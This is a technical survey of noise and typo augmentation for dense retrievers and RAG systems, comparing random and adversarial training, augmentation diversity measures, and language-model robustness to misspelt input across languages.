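Suppose documents A, B and C score 3, 1 and 0. The probability of drawing them in that order is 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62, and its negative logarithm, the loss, is 0.48. If an attack raises C's score to 2, the probability falls to 0.67 × 0.27 = 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.72. The KL divergence for the same attack is only 0.15.

#### Random and adversarial synonyms compared

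The experiments also tested random synonyms, which makes them one of the few comparisons of random and adversarial training on the same search task. Liu and colleagues generated adversarial examples for 100,000 MS MARCO training queries. They then tested the re-rankers on 1,000 other queries, with nine attacked passages in each list of 100. These are the results for BERT:

| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attacks that raised a passage's rank |
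|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63% |
| Adversarial synonyms, usual loss | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55% |
| PIAT with KL divergence | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41% |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38% |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36% |

Training on random synonyms already prevented many attacks from succeeding. Choosing the most harmful synonyms added 0.014 to the MRR@10 under attack, and changing the loss function added another 0.023 to 0.028. PIAT also avoided the small drop in performance on clean lists that both simpler methods caused. Two other neural re-rankers showed the same pattern.

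The loss thus seems to matter more than the search, but nobody combined PIAT's loss with random synonyms, which would show how much the search adds. The test also used the same kind of attack as the adversarial training, which gave that training an advantage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only one type of attack and that generating the examples can be slow.

The balance between the two terms also matters. When Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 0.8, high values made the ranker much less robust for little gain on clean lists, and low values did the opposite.

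#### What applies to queries

PIAT's loss would need little change to work with misspelt queries. With the KL divergence, it would be self-teaching plus an inner search for the typo that most changes the clean query's ranking. ListNet or ListMLE could replace the KL divergence, since they also need only two sets of scores for the same passages.

The gains against synonym attacks may not be the same size for typos in queries. A synonym attack changes the scores of a few documents while the scores of competing documents stay the same, but a typo changes the scores of all passages at once. A website owner can also keep trying synonyms until a page rises in the ranking, whereas a person who mistypes a query makes the most damaging typo only by accident.

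### Training on random noise, testing on the worst case

A search for recent work found no experiment that trained the same dense retriever once on random typos and once on the most damaging ones. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from language models.

Steger and colleagues studied how models handle correctly spelled text that is split into unusual tokens, such as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of "revolution". A typo breaks up words in a similar way, but it also changes the letters. When a Llama model with about a billion parameters had trained only on normal splits, random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. Training on random splits removed most of this drop without reducing accuracy on normally split text.

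The choice of random generator made a large difference in the worst case. StochasTok, Sims and Foster's generator, repeatedly picks a token and cuts it in two, which favours some splits and never produces others. Steger and colleagues built two generators that can produce more of the possible splits and sample them evenly. Models trained with StochasTok performed well on random splits, but when a greedy search chose the split, they did markedly worse than models trained with the new generators.

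Training on random noise can therefore give some protection against the worst case if the noise covers the changes that a search could find. For typos, this favors a generator that can produce every type of error at every position, even errors that users rarely make. Developers should also try a broader random generator before they run an adversarial search.

Typos that ignore the keyboard layout may already be harder for models than real ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares keyboard-based typos with ones that use random letters, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Random letters did significantly more harm in tasks where the model had to write an answer, especially if the task required reasoning. They may do more harm because the models had seen many keyboard slips in their training text. In a test of whether one sentence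 follows from another, the difference was small and not significant. A search for the most damaging typos could produce ones even less like those people make.

Too many adversarial examples can also make a model specialise in one attack. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) describes experiments with ELECTRA-small, a small language model, trained on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions with a misleading sentence in the passage. Mixtures with 10% or 20% adversarial examples gave the best balance between clean and adversarial results. Performance collapsed at 30% and above. The researchers suspected that the model was learning the quirks of this attack, so they added 715 examples with other distractions, such as wrong names and misleading numbers, to the original 1,779. These attacks altered passages instead of questions, so the best share for misspelt queries may be different.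 Training with random typos works well when half the queries contain them.

### When an adversarial search is worth the cost

Random typos are the better starting point for most search engines because they take almost no effort to generate, cover the range of errors that users make, and have direct support from the experiments on misspelt queries. Adversarial training is more attractive where a rare failure has serious consequences. A pharmacy, for example, might accept slightly worse results on average if fewer misspelt drug names led to the wrong product.

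Developers can use their existing distorted test queries to check for a worst-case problem. If they have ten misspelt copies of each query, they can record each query's lowest score as well as its average. Suppose the average MRR@10 is 0.30 and the average of the lowest scores is 0.05. Most queries then have at least one typo that ruins their results, even though the typical typo does limited damage. The lowest of ten scores is only an estimate of the worst case, since hundreds of other typos are possible.

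If the lowest scores are poor, a small search may be enough:

1. For each training query, generate four random typos and reject any that turn a word into another plausible one.
2. Encode all four and compute their losses with the current encoder, using the passage vectors already in the batch.
3. Train on the typo with the highest loss in some batches, perhaps 10–20% at first, and on a random typo in the others.
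4. Compare the average and lowest scores with those of a retriever trained only on random typos, using errors from a different generator as well.

This compromise adds little computation because queries are short and the passages don't need to be encoded again. None of the experiments above tested it on misspelt queries, so the number of typos and the share of batches are only starting values.

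## How varied the noise should be, and how close to the original query

Developers have to decide how many typos to put into each training query and how many misspelt versions of it to use. More typos and more versions prepare the retriever for more of what users may enter. But each extra typo also raises the chance that the passage paired with the query no longer fits it, in which case the retriever trains on a wrong answer.

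In this example, each row adds one letter change to the row above. The correct passage explains when to plant beets.

| Typos | Query | Does the passage still answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | when to plant beets | Yes |
| 1 | when to plnat beets | Yes |
| 2 | wehn to plnat beets | Yes |
| 3 | wehn to plnat beats | Yes, because nobody plants "beats" |
| 4 | wehn to plnat beans | No, the query now asks about beans |
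| 5 | wehn to plnat bans | No, the crop is anyone's guess |

The query loses its original meaning at the fourth typo. If the training batch also contains a passage about planting beans, the contrastive loss pulls the query towards the beet passage and away from the bean passage, even though a user who typed this query would want the bean passage.

The number of typos is only a rough guide to whether a query's meaning has changed, since a single wrong letter can change the meaning of one query, while a longer query may keep its meaning after several. But the risk grows with each typo. If each typo had a 3% chance of changing the meaning, 3% of queries with one typo would have a wrong label, as would about 14% of queries with five.

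In *How to Train Your DRAGON*, Lin, Asai and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem for queries that software generates from a passage. They point out that other methods assume the passage is relevant to the query, which "may not be true". They instead run each query through several existing retrievers and treat passages from the top ten results as correct. This would work badly for misspelt queries, because an ordinary retriever often returns the wrong passages for them. Developers who train on typos therefore have to keep the original passage and limit the noise.

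### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, propose a measure for each side of the trade-off. The first is

affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D).

Here m is a model trained on clean data, D is a set of held-out examples, D′ is the same set after augmentation, and A is the model's accuracy. An affinity of 0 means the model is as accurate on the augmented examples as on the originals. A more negative value means the augmented data is less like what the model has learned.

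Diversity is a model's final training loss on the augmented data. More varied data should be harder to fit, so the loss stays higher.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 ways of altering the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 223 for ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. Neither measure alone predicted how much an alteration would help. Alterations generally gave better results if they were more diverse at the same affinity, or had higher affinity at the same diversity. Some alterations lowered the clean model's accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, yet training on them raised the final accuracy by more than 2 points. When the researchers rotated between 10% and 90% of the images by 60 degrees, affinity fell steadily as the share grew, but the final accuracy was highest at an intermediate share.

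#### The same measures for queries

For a retriever, MRR@10 can replace accuracy. The example below uses invented numbers, with four held-out queries to measure affinity and four training queries to measure diversity.

| | Clean | One typo per query | A typo in every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct passage, plain retriever | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 20 | 5, 30, 50, 200 |
| MRR@10 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
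| Affinity | – | −0.25 | −0.64 |
| Correct passage's share after noise training | – | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Diversity (average of −log share) | – | 0.31 | 1.23 |

Putting a typo in every word gives higher diversity and lower affinity than adding a single typo, as expected. But both measures are harder to interpret for queries than for images.

Affinity is the distorted score minus the clean score, so it reflects both how fragile the plain retriever is and how much meaning the noise has destroyed. The plain retriever in the DST experiments had an affinity of −0.188, although most people would still understand nearly all of the misspelt queries. Low affinity is therefore no reason to reject typo noise, and it may even show where training can help most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) instead defines affinity as the ratio of the two accuracies. For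 a retriever, this ratio is 1 minus the drop rate, so it also fails to separate the retriever's fragility from the loss of meaning.

High training loss can also come from wrong labels, which are as hard to fit as unusual typos. If the generator replaced every letter at random, a retriever choosing among 128 passages could do no better than give each the same probability, for a loss of log 128, or 4.85. Measured by training loss, this noise would be extremely diverse, but the queries would contain no information. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that maximizing training loss with no other limit would end up erasing the images.

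They also had a different goal, higher accuracy on clean images. In their tests, switching the augmentation off partway through training often helped. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so only in the first third made the model slightly more accurate than one trained on clean images. This advice may not apply to noise injection, because a retriever that finished its training on clean queries might lose some of its robustness to typos.

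### Measuring diversity without labels

Training loss can only be computed for labelled data, and only after a model has trained on it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *DivAug*, propose a measure that needs no labels. They give a model several versions of the same input and compute how far its outputs are from their average:

Variance Diversity = average of ‖pⱼ − p̄‖².

For a retriever, pⱼ would be the shares it assigns to the passages for version j of a query, and p̄ would be the average over all versions. If the shares of three passages are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for one version and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for another, the average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the Variance Diversity is 0.02. If the second version's shares are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the Variance Diversity rises to 0.245. A developer could compute this for a log of queries without marking the correct passages.

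The measure comes from an expansion of the loss much like Bishop's for small random noise. The expansion shows that training on several versions of an input penalises differences between the model's outputs for them, so versions with very different outputs have a stronger effect. The DivAug method creates eight random versions of each image and trains on four whose outputs are far apart. It reached 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% for four versions picked at random.

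Variance Diversity and training loss were highly correlated, so the main advantage of the new measure is that it doesn't need labels. More diversity wasn't always better. RandAugment, which picks alterations at random, was more diverse than an older method, AutoAugment, but slightly less accurate (96.1% against 96.3%). DivAug, however, had the highest diversity, the lowest affinity and the best accuracy of the methods compared. Liu, Jin and colleagues suggest there is a "sweet spot" between diversity and affinity.

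DivAug looked for variety only within fixed limits. For example, it never rotated an image by more than 30 degrees. Queries need such a limit even more. A good retriever gives very different outputs for "beets" and "beans", so a method that picked the most diverse versions would favour typos that change the meaning. Developers should filter out those typos first and look for variety among the rest.

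A filter is still needed with measures designed for text. *Text AutoAugment* (2021) measures diversity by the share of distinct word pairs in the augmented sentences, and preserved meaning by the similarity between the vectors of the original and altered sentences. Almost any typo creates new word pairs, so "plnat beets" and "palnt beets" would raise the diversity score though they add little real variety. The similarity score relies on an encoder that may represent typos poorly.

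### Matching the strength to what users type

Research on images suggests that the noise in training should be about as strong as the noise at test time. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced a share of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits with random values and kept the labels correct. They varied this share separately in the training and test images. For each noise level in the test images, the best training level was close to that level.

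Very strong noise changed what the networks learned. When about 90% of the pixels were replaced, they did little more than compare each picture with the average picture of each digit. A retriever trained on badly garbled queries might learn a query's general subject but miss the details, though this is only an analogy.

Experiments on text show a similar pattern. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes translation models trained with different amounts of simulated manuscript damage. Those trained with little noise did best on clean text but got worse fastest as the damage increased. Training with 50% noise was a good compromise.

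If most misspelt queries contain one typo, the rule suggests training mainly on queries with one typo and including a smaller number with two. The rule applies to how much noise a query contains, which is separate from the share of training queries that contain any noise.

Two studies suggest that the share of noisy training examples isn't critical. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that adding typing noise to half of a text classifier's training examples raised its accuracy on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6%, closing about half the gap to its 96.4% accuracy on clean text, without reducing the latter. For image classifiers, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found a large benefit with only 5% noisy training images and little further change beyond 10%. A retriever might also need fewer noisy queries than the usual half,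 but the retrieval experiments described so far did not test this.

### How many misspelt versions of each query

*Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* includes the most direct test of how many versions are worthwhile. Its developers trained the same BERT retriever with DST and between 1 and 60 misspelt versions of each query, all from the five letter operations. These are the MRR@10 scores on MS MARCO:

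| Versions per query | Misspelt queries | Clean queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.334 | 18 hours |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.334 | 20 hours |
| 20 | 0.260 | 0.335 | 23 hours |
| 40 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 31 hours |
| 60 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 39 hours |

The first ten misspelt versions of each query brought most of the gain and added two hours of training. After 20, the score on misspelt queries no longer changed. The DST paper recommends 40 versions and describes a decline after that, but only the score on clean queries fell, and the difference of 0.004 could easily be chance.

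*Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* repeated the test with up to 40 versions and found the same plateau. DST scored 0.251 with one version, 0.258 with ten and 0.259 with 40. When the loss counted all the versions as correct, the scores were 0.251, 0.260 and 0.261, so changing the loss didn't make large numbers of versions much more useful.

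The retriever had not seen every possible typo at that point, since even a two-word query has hundreds. The encoder probably learns most of what the five operations can teach it from a few examples per query, because typos in other queries break words up in similar ways. With 20 versions, DST still scored 0.075 lower on misspelt queries than on clean ones, and more typos of the same kind did not narrow the gap.

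Even training on one version of a query at a time provides some variety if each pass through the data uses a new typo. In the repeat of the test, training ran for up to 150,000 steps of 16 queries each. That is about six passes through some 400,000 training queries, so each query could appear with six different typos over the course of training.

New typos in each pass are better than one fixed set. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered each image once and reused the altered version throughout training, accuracy was almost always lower than with clean images. Making new alterations each time always gave better results than reusing the fixed versions. A developer who lacks the compute for DST with 20 versions can still get this benefit from plain augmentation.

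The DST test changed only the number of versions, so it doesn't show whether two typos per query would work better than one, or whether a new kind of error, such as a missing space, would help more than another ten letter changes.

### Similarity to the original and to neighbouring queries

The DST paper also checks where the encoder places misspelt queries. For many queries, it computes the original's cosine similarity to its misspelt version and to neighbouring queries, then plots how often each value occurs.

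In a robust retriever, a query's similarities to its misspelt versions are high and overlap little with its similarities to neighbouring queries. In the plots, DST separated the two groups better than self-teaching or a plain retriever did. Its passage-to-query terms are meant to produce this separation.

Developers can use the same comparison to detect noise that has gone too far. The similarities below are invented, for an encoder that already copes with single typos:

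| Corrupted query | Similarity to "when to plant beets" | Similarity to "when to plant beans" |
|---|---|---|
| when to plnat beets | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| wehn to plnat beats | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| wehn to plnat beans | 0.79 | 0.93 |

A corrupted query that is closer to a query for another passage than to its original probably shouldn't keep the original's passage. A developer can measure the share of such queries at each strength of noise. If the share is 2% with one typo, 4% with two and 15% with three, three typos are probably too many. The comparison has to exclude other queries for the same passage, because it is harmless for a misspelt query to be close to a paraphrase of its original.

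The result of this check depends on the encoder. A plain encoder places many harmless typos near the wrong queries, so it would make even mild noise look excessive. An encoder trained on the strong noise under test may have learned from wrong pairs that "beans" means "beets", so it could make excessive noise look acceptable. A retriever trained on single typos is less prone to both errors, though it still helps to have a person read some of the queries it flags.

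### New queries written by language models

Typos change the spelling of an existing query, while language models can add a different kind of variety by writing new queries for a passage. Researchers have recently studied how many of these new queries are useful.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Scalability of LLM-Based Data Augmentation for Retrieval*, Chitale, Santra and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 models to write questions for the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. They varied how many passages received questions and how many questions each received, up to seven. They trained four small retrievers and tested them on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields.

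The new questions raised recall at 100, but the gains levelled off as the number of questions grew. Results for nDCG@10 were mixed, with slightly lower scores on some kinds of task. Retrievers already trained extensively on text pairs, such as Contriever and E5, gained much less than plain BERT.

With the smaller language models, writing one question for every passage worked better than writing five questions for a quarter of the passages, even though it produced 8.8 million new questions instead of 11 million. Chitale and colleagues attribute this to overlap between questions about the same passage, which often differed only in wording.

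#### When several queries per passage help

A prompt that asks for different kinds of query can reduce this overlap. Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, had GPT-4o-mini write factual questions, comparisons, keyword queries and other types for each passage. As a control, it wrote sets of near-paraphrases. Several varied queries per passage helped on some datasets and did harm on others. These are Contriever's nDCG@10 scores, multiplied by 100, after training on varied queries for 8,000 passages:

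| Queries per passage | NovelHopQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 66.0 |
| 5 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 58.0 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the test questions, which they measure by the number of different content words (words other than stopwords). NovelHopQA, a set of questions about novels, averages 11.6 content words per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA averages 6.3. They recommend varied queries for tasks with more than ten content words, advise against them for tasks with fewer than seven, and suggest testing them for tasks in between.

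The evidence for these thresholds is limited. The correlations between content words and the benefit of variety are at least 0.95, but each was calculated from only four datasets. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as the retriever, varied queries also did better than near-paraphrases on 2WikiMultiHopQA (62.1 against 60.1), contrary to the rule.

Correlations of this kind can also depend on how researchers group the data. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares 11 ways of augmenting text for classification. It found that the evenness of the labels in the augmented data had a correlation of −0.17 with performance within datasets, but +0.72 when all the datasets were pooled.

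The two studies of generated queries are compatible. Feng and colleagues found that Contriever scored 52.9 on new MS MARCO queries when trained on one query for each of 80,000 passages, and 48.9 when trained on five queries for each of 8,000 passages. On questions that need several facts, the five-query set did better, scoring 54.4 against 52.8. Covering more passages helped with queries like those in training, while having several queries per passage helped with more complex ones.

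#### What carries over to typos

Three of these findings probably hold for typos:

- The gains level off, as they did for DST after 10 to 20 versions.
- Near-copies add little. With a fixed budget, it makes more sense to misspell many different queries than to make many versions of a few.
- Well-trained retrievers gain less. The large general-purpose retrievers lose fewer points to typos in the first place.

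The content-word thresholds don't carry over to typo training. MS MARCO queries average only six words in total, so following the thresholds would mean avoiding variety, yet typo training works well on them. The two kinds of variety also differ, because a new question can cover another part of the passage and so give the retriever new information, while a misspelt query should mean exactly what the original did.

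### Setting the strength and the number of versions

None of the retrieval experiments above varied the number of typos per query while keeping everything else the same, so developers have to find the best strength for their own data. They can do this in six steps:

1. Set aside held-out queries with known passages, and split them into one set for choosing settings and another for the final test. Make several misspelt copies of each query with a generator that differs from the training one, and add real misspelt queries if a search log is available.

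2. Find the upper limit for strength by reading. Generate 100 queries with one typo, 100 with two and 100 with three. Show a person only the misspelt query, ask what the user wanted, and compare the answer with the original. Reject a strength if more than about 5% of the queries have lost their meaning, or improve the filter and try again. With 100 queries this is a rough check, since an observed 5% could mean a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%.

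3. Train one retriever for each strength that passed, with one new typo-ridden version of a query each time it comes up. Keep the share of corrupted queries, the loss and the number of training steps the same. Include a mixture, for example 80% single and 20% double typos.

4. Compare the retrievers by the score that users would experience on average. If a share s of real queries is misspelt, this is (1 − s) × clean score + s × misspelt score. Also look at the two scores separately.

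5. With the best strength, try 10 and then 20 versions per query if the training method can use several at once. Repeat each run with a different random seed, and stop when the gain is no larger than the difference between repeats. In the DST test, 20 versions instead of one would raise the average score by only 0.002 if 15% of queries were misspelt, so one version may be enough.

6. Run the similarity check on the chosen noise and read the queries that are closer to a neighbour than to their original. If many have changed their meaning, tighten the filter and retrain. Then use the final test set once, to compare the finished retriever with one trained only on clean queries.

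## Language models and RAG systems that receive noisy questions

Developers of a RAG system could train the retriever or the language model on noisy queries, so they first need to know how much harm typos do and in which part of the system.

### How much typos harm language models

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports the broadest test of language models without retrieval. It covers 12 languages and 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. It tests three sizes from each family, between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and two versions of each size. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned version has also learned to follow requests.

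The typo generator, MulTypo, imitates people who type with ten fingers on the keyboard of their own language. It picks each word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because people make more typos in longer words. In "when to plant beets", the probabilities are 25% for "when", 18% for "to" and 28% each for "plant" and "beets". It never picks the first letter of a word and is more likely to pick letters near the end. It replaces a letter only with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It does not change numbers, since that would change the answer to a maths problem.

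On average, English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when errors were generated without using the keyboard layout. But errors that look natural don't necessarily match those of a particular group of users. Insertions make up 15% of MulTypo's typos, whereas Kuznetsov and Urdiales measured 33% in their search logs.

The results below are for instruction-tuned models given input with one typo for every ten words. They average five tasks and all the languages available for each. The points lost are calculated from the scores and drop rates.

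| Model | Parameters | Score with typos | Drop rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
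| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but they also report that the larger Gemma and OLMo models have lower drop rates. Both statements are correct because the largest and smallest models in these two families lose about the same number of points, which is a smaller share of the largest models' much higher clean scores.

The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. Qwen3 models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well with one typo per ten words as without typos, but their score on questions about a short text fell from just over 50 to about 45. With seven typos per ten words, their score on school maths problems fell from about 40 to 27. The numbers in those problems were intact, so the models must have misread the words that explain how the numbers relate. Such a mistake early in a solution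 also spoils later steps. Accuracy also fell on harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

Tests in English can make a model look more robust than it is in other languages. With one typo per ten words, Gemma's average score in English rose from 56.4 to 57.5, while its score in Russian fell by 11.9%. Qwen's score fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Scarce training text may explain the result for Bengali, but Russian text is plentiful, so the script may matter too. When Gemma models translated between English and other languages, typos did more harm when the misspelt text was not in English.

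MulTypo's errors may be too mild at high rates. The researchers also tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on maths problems with errors that people had corrected on Wikipedia. At one error per ten words, the model scored 53.8 with MulTypo's errors and 53.3 with the Wikipedia errors. At seven per ten, it scored 38.8 with MulTypo's and 16.4 with Wikipedia's. Some of the Wikipedia corrections replace a word with one of a different meaning, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

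#### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the base models did. On maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 with four typos per ten words. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning may make models more vulnerable to typos. Some of the larger loss could reflect the higher starting score, since a model can't lose points on problems it already gets wrong.

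Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, provide a second test of this claim. They gave 12 open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. They put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and left the answer choices unchanged. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Clean | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
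|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 46.0 | 44.7 | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 61.8 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 50.2 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 68.0 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tuned | 68.7 | 65.9 | 62.0 | 58.1 |
| Phi-4 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 70.1 |

The study includes four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. With typos in half the words, the tuned version lost more points than the base version for Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but fewer for Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Instruction tuning therefore had no consistent effect on robustness to typos. Kodavali and Singh report that tuned models were more robust in a separate test, but that test changed what the instructions asked for, not their spelling.

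Across all 12 models, typos in a tenth of the words lowered the score by an average of 1.6 points, and typos in half the words lowered it by 6.1. Removing a letter from half the words lowered it by 5.4 points, while doubling a letter lowered it by only 2.7. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell the most, although its score without typos was almost the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B. Kodavali and Singh suspect that its training data contained little noisy text, because its developers used synthetic text and filtered web pages. This would fit the idea that models learn to handle typos from the mistakes in ordinary web text.

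Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between model size and robustness. They also describe Gemma 2 2B as resilient, which is doubtful. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, adding typos to a tenth of the words triples its score from 7.4 to 22.2. Typos are unlikely to help that much, so the score without typos is probably wrong.

Putting more examples in the prompt didn't make models more robust either. The MulTypo tests used zero, one, three or five examples. For Gemma and Qwen, scores rose with up to three examples, but the gap between scores on clean and misspelt questions stayed about the same. Examples show a model the format of the task, which doesn't help it recognise misspelt words.

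#### Japanese input errors

Many people type Japanese by entering the pronunciation in Latin letters, which an input program converts to Japanese script, so one wrong key can change several characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five errors that arise in this way. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions.

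| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.609 |
| Two keys swapped | 参加 ("participation") becomes 三亜k (meaningless) | 0.562 |
| Wrong key pressed | 乗せる ("place on") becomes の節 ("phrase") | 0.542 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 ("participation") becomes 酸化 ("oxidation") | 0.605 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | minecraft becomes みねcらft | 0.609 |
| Wide letters instead of normal ones | AI becomes ＡＩ | 0.610 |

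Only the two keyboard slips lowered average accuracy noticeably. Choosing a wrong word that sounded the same did little harm, even when it changed the meaning of a phrase, because the rest of the question usually contained enough information. For example, in a question about Nintendo consoles in 2024, the word for "currently" became the word for "original sin", and a model still answered correctly.

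The results for the last two errors probably understate the harm, because those errors can only occur in questions that contain Latin letters or digits, and some questions probably stayed the same. For noise training in Japanese, the results suggest corrupting the keystrokes and converting them again, much as Hu and colleagues did for Chinese, because changing characters in the finished text would rarely produce strings like 三亜k.

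None of these three studies tested the largest commercial models. Kodavali and Singh say it is still unknown whether models with more than 14 billion parameters are more robust.

### Which part of a RAG system fails

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* describes a way to test each part of a RAG system separately. The researchers used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave them misspelt questions in three settings:

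- In the closed-book setting, the model receives no passages and answers from memory.
- In the oracle setting, it receives only the correct passages, as if the retriever never made a mistake.
- In the full system, it receives the top five passages from a real retriever.

An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical collection.

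Typos greatly reduced performance in the closed-book setting, but the models mostly recovered when they had the correct passages, especially if only 10% of the words contained a typo. This is probably because the passages contain the correct spelling of the misspelt name and limit what the question could mean. Results on closed-book benchmarks such as MMLU may therefore overstate how much typos affect the language model in a RAG system. However, typos can also harm the full system by preventing the correct passages from reaching the model.

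To find out which part was responsible, the researchers compared changes question by question. They recorded how much a typo changed the retriever's recall and how much it changed the final answer, then calculated the correlation between the two. They did the same for the language model's answers in the closed-book and oracle settings. These are the correlations with the full system's answers for Llama 3.1 8B and BGE-base, a small dense retriever:

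| Questions | Words with typos | Retriever | Closed-book answers | Oracle answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10% | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Natural Questions | 25% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ | 10% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BioASQ | 25% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The full system's answers changed most consistently on the questions where the retriever's results changed. But the correlations are weak, partly because a system can miss one relevant passage and still answer from another, or from what the language model learned in training. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that changes in retrieval account for only 16% (0.40²) of the variation in answer changes.

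Other distortions affected different parts of the system. For BioASQ questions that GPT-4o had padded with unnecessary information, the correlation was 0.05 for the retriever and 0.35 for the oracle answers. The padding apparently affected the language model directly, so a more robust retriever would be unlikely to help much. Developers can run the same three tests on their own system before deciding which component to train.

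### What a noise-trained retriever adds

If the retriever causes most of the errors in the answers, training it on typos should prevent many of them. *QE-RAG* tested this on six question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, WebQuestions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The researchers made two noisy versions of each set, with 20% or 40% of the questions corrupted. They used three kinds of error: misspellings from a dictionary, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, and letters replaced by similar-looking ones, as when software misreads handwriting. Misspellings were three times as common as each of the others. The program selected each word with a probability of 30%, then altered characters in the selected words with a probability of 30%. An average Natural Questions query has 9.4 words, so about three were candidates for an error, which is heavier noise than a single typo per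 query.

The researchers trained BGE-base on HotpotQA twice, once with clean questions and once with 20% of the questions corrupted. Each retriever passed three passages to Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B, two language models from 2024. The researchers scored the final answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "Neil Armstrong" and the model writes "astronaut Neil Armstrong", two of its three words are correct and no expected word is missing, so the F1 score is 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

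The table gives averages over the six sets and both language models. The correction method in the last row also uses the noise-trained retriever. The last column is an estimate that assumes the corrupted questions are no easier or harder than the others.

| System | All questions clean | 20% corrupted | Loss | Corrupted questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 41.84 | 38.04 | 3.80 | about 23 |
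| Noise-trained retriever | 42.33 | 39.09 | 3.24 | about 26 |
| Retrieval-aided correction | 42.33 | 40.16 | 2.17 | about 31 |

The losses look small because four fifths of the questions are still clean. A fall of 3.80 points over the whole set means that standard RAG loses an average of about 3.80 / 0.20 = 19 points on the corrupted questions, almost half its score on them. Llama 3 has results at both noise levels, and they fit this calculation: standard RAG lost an average of 3.6 points when 20% of the questions were corrupted and 7.1 when 40% were.

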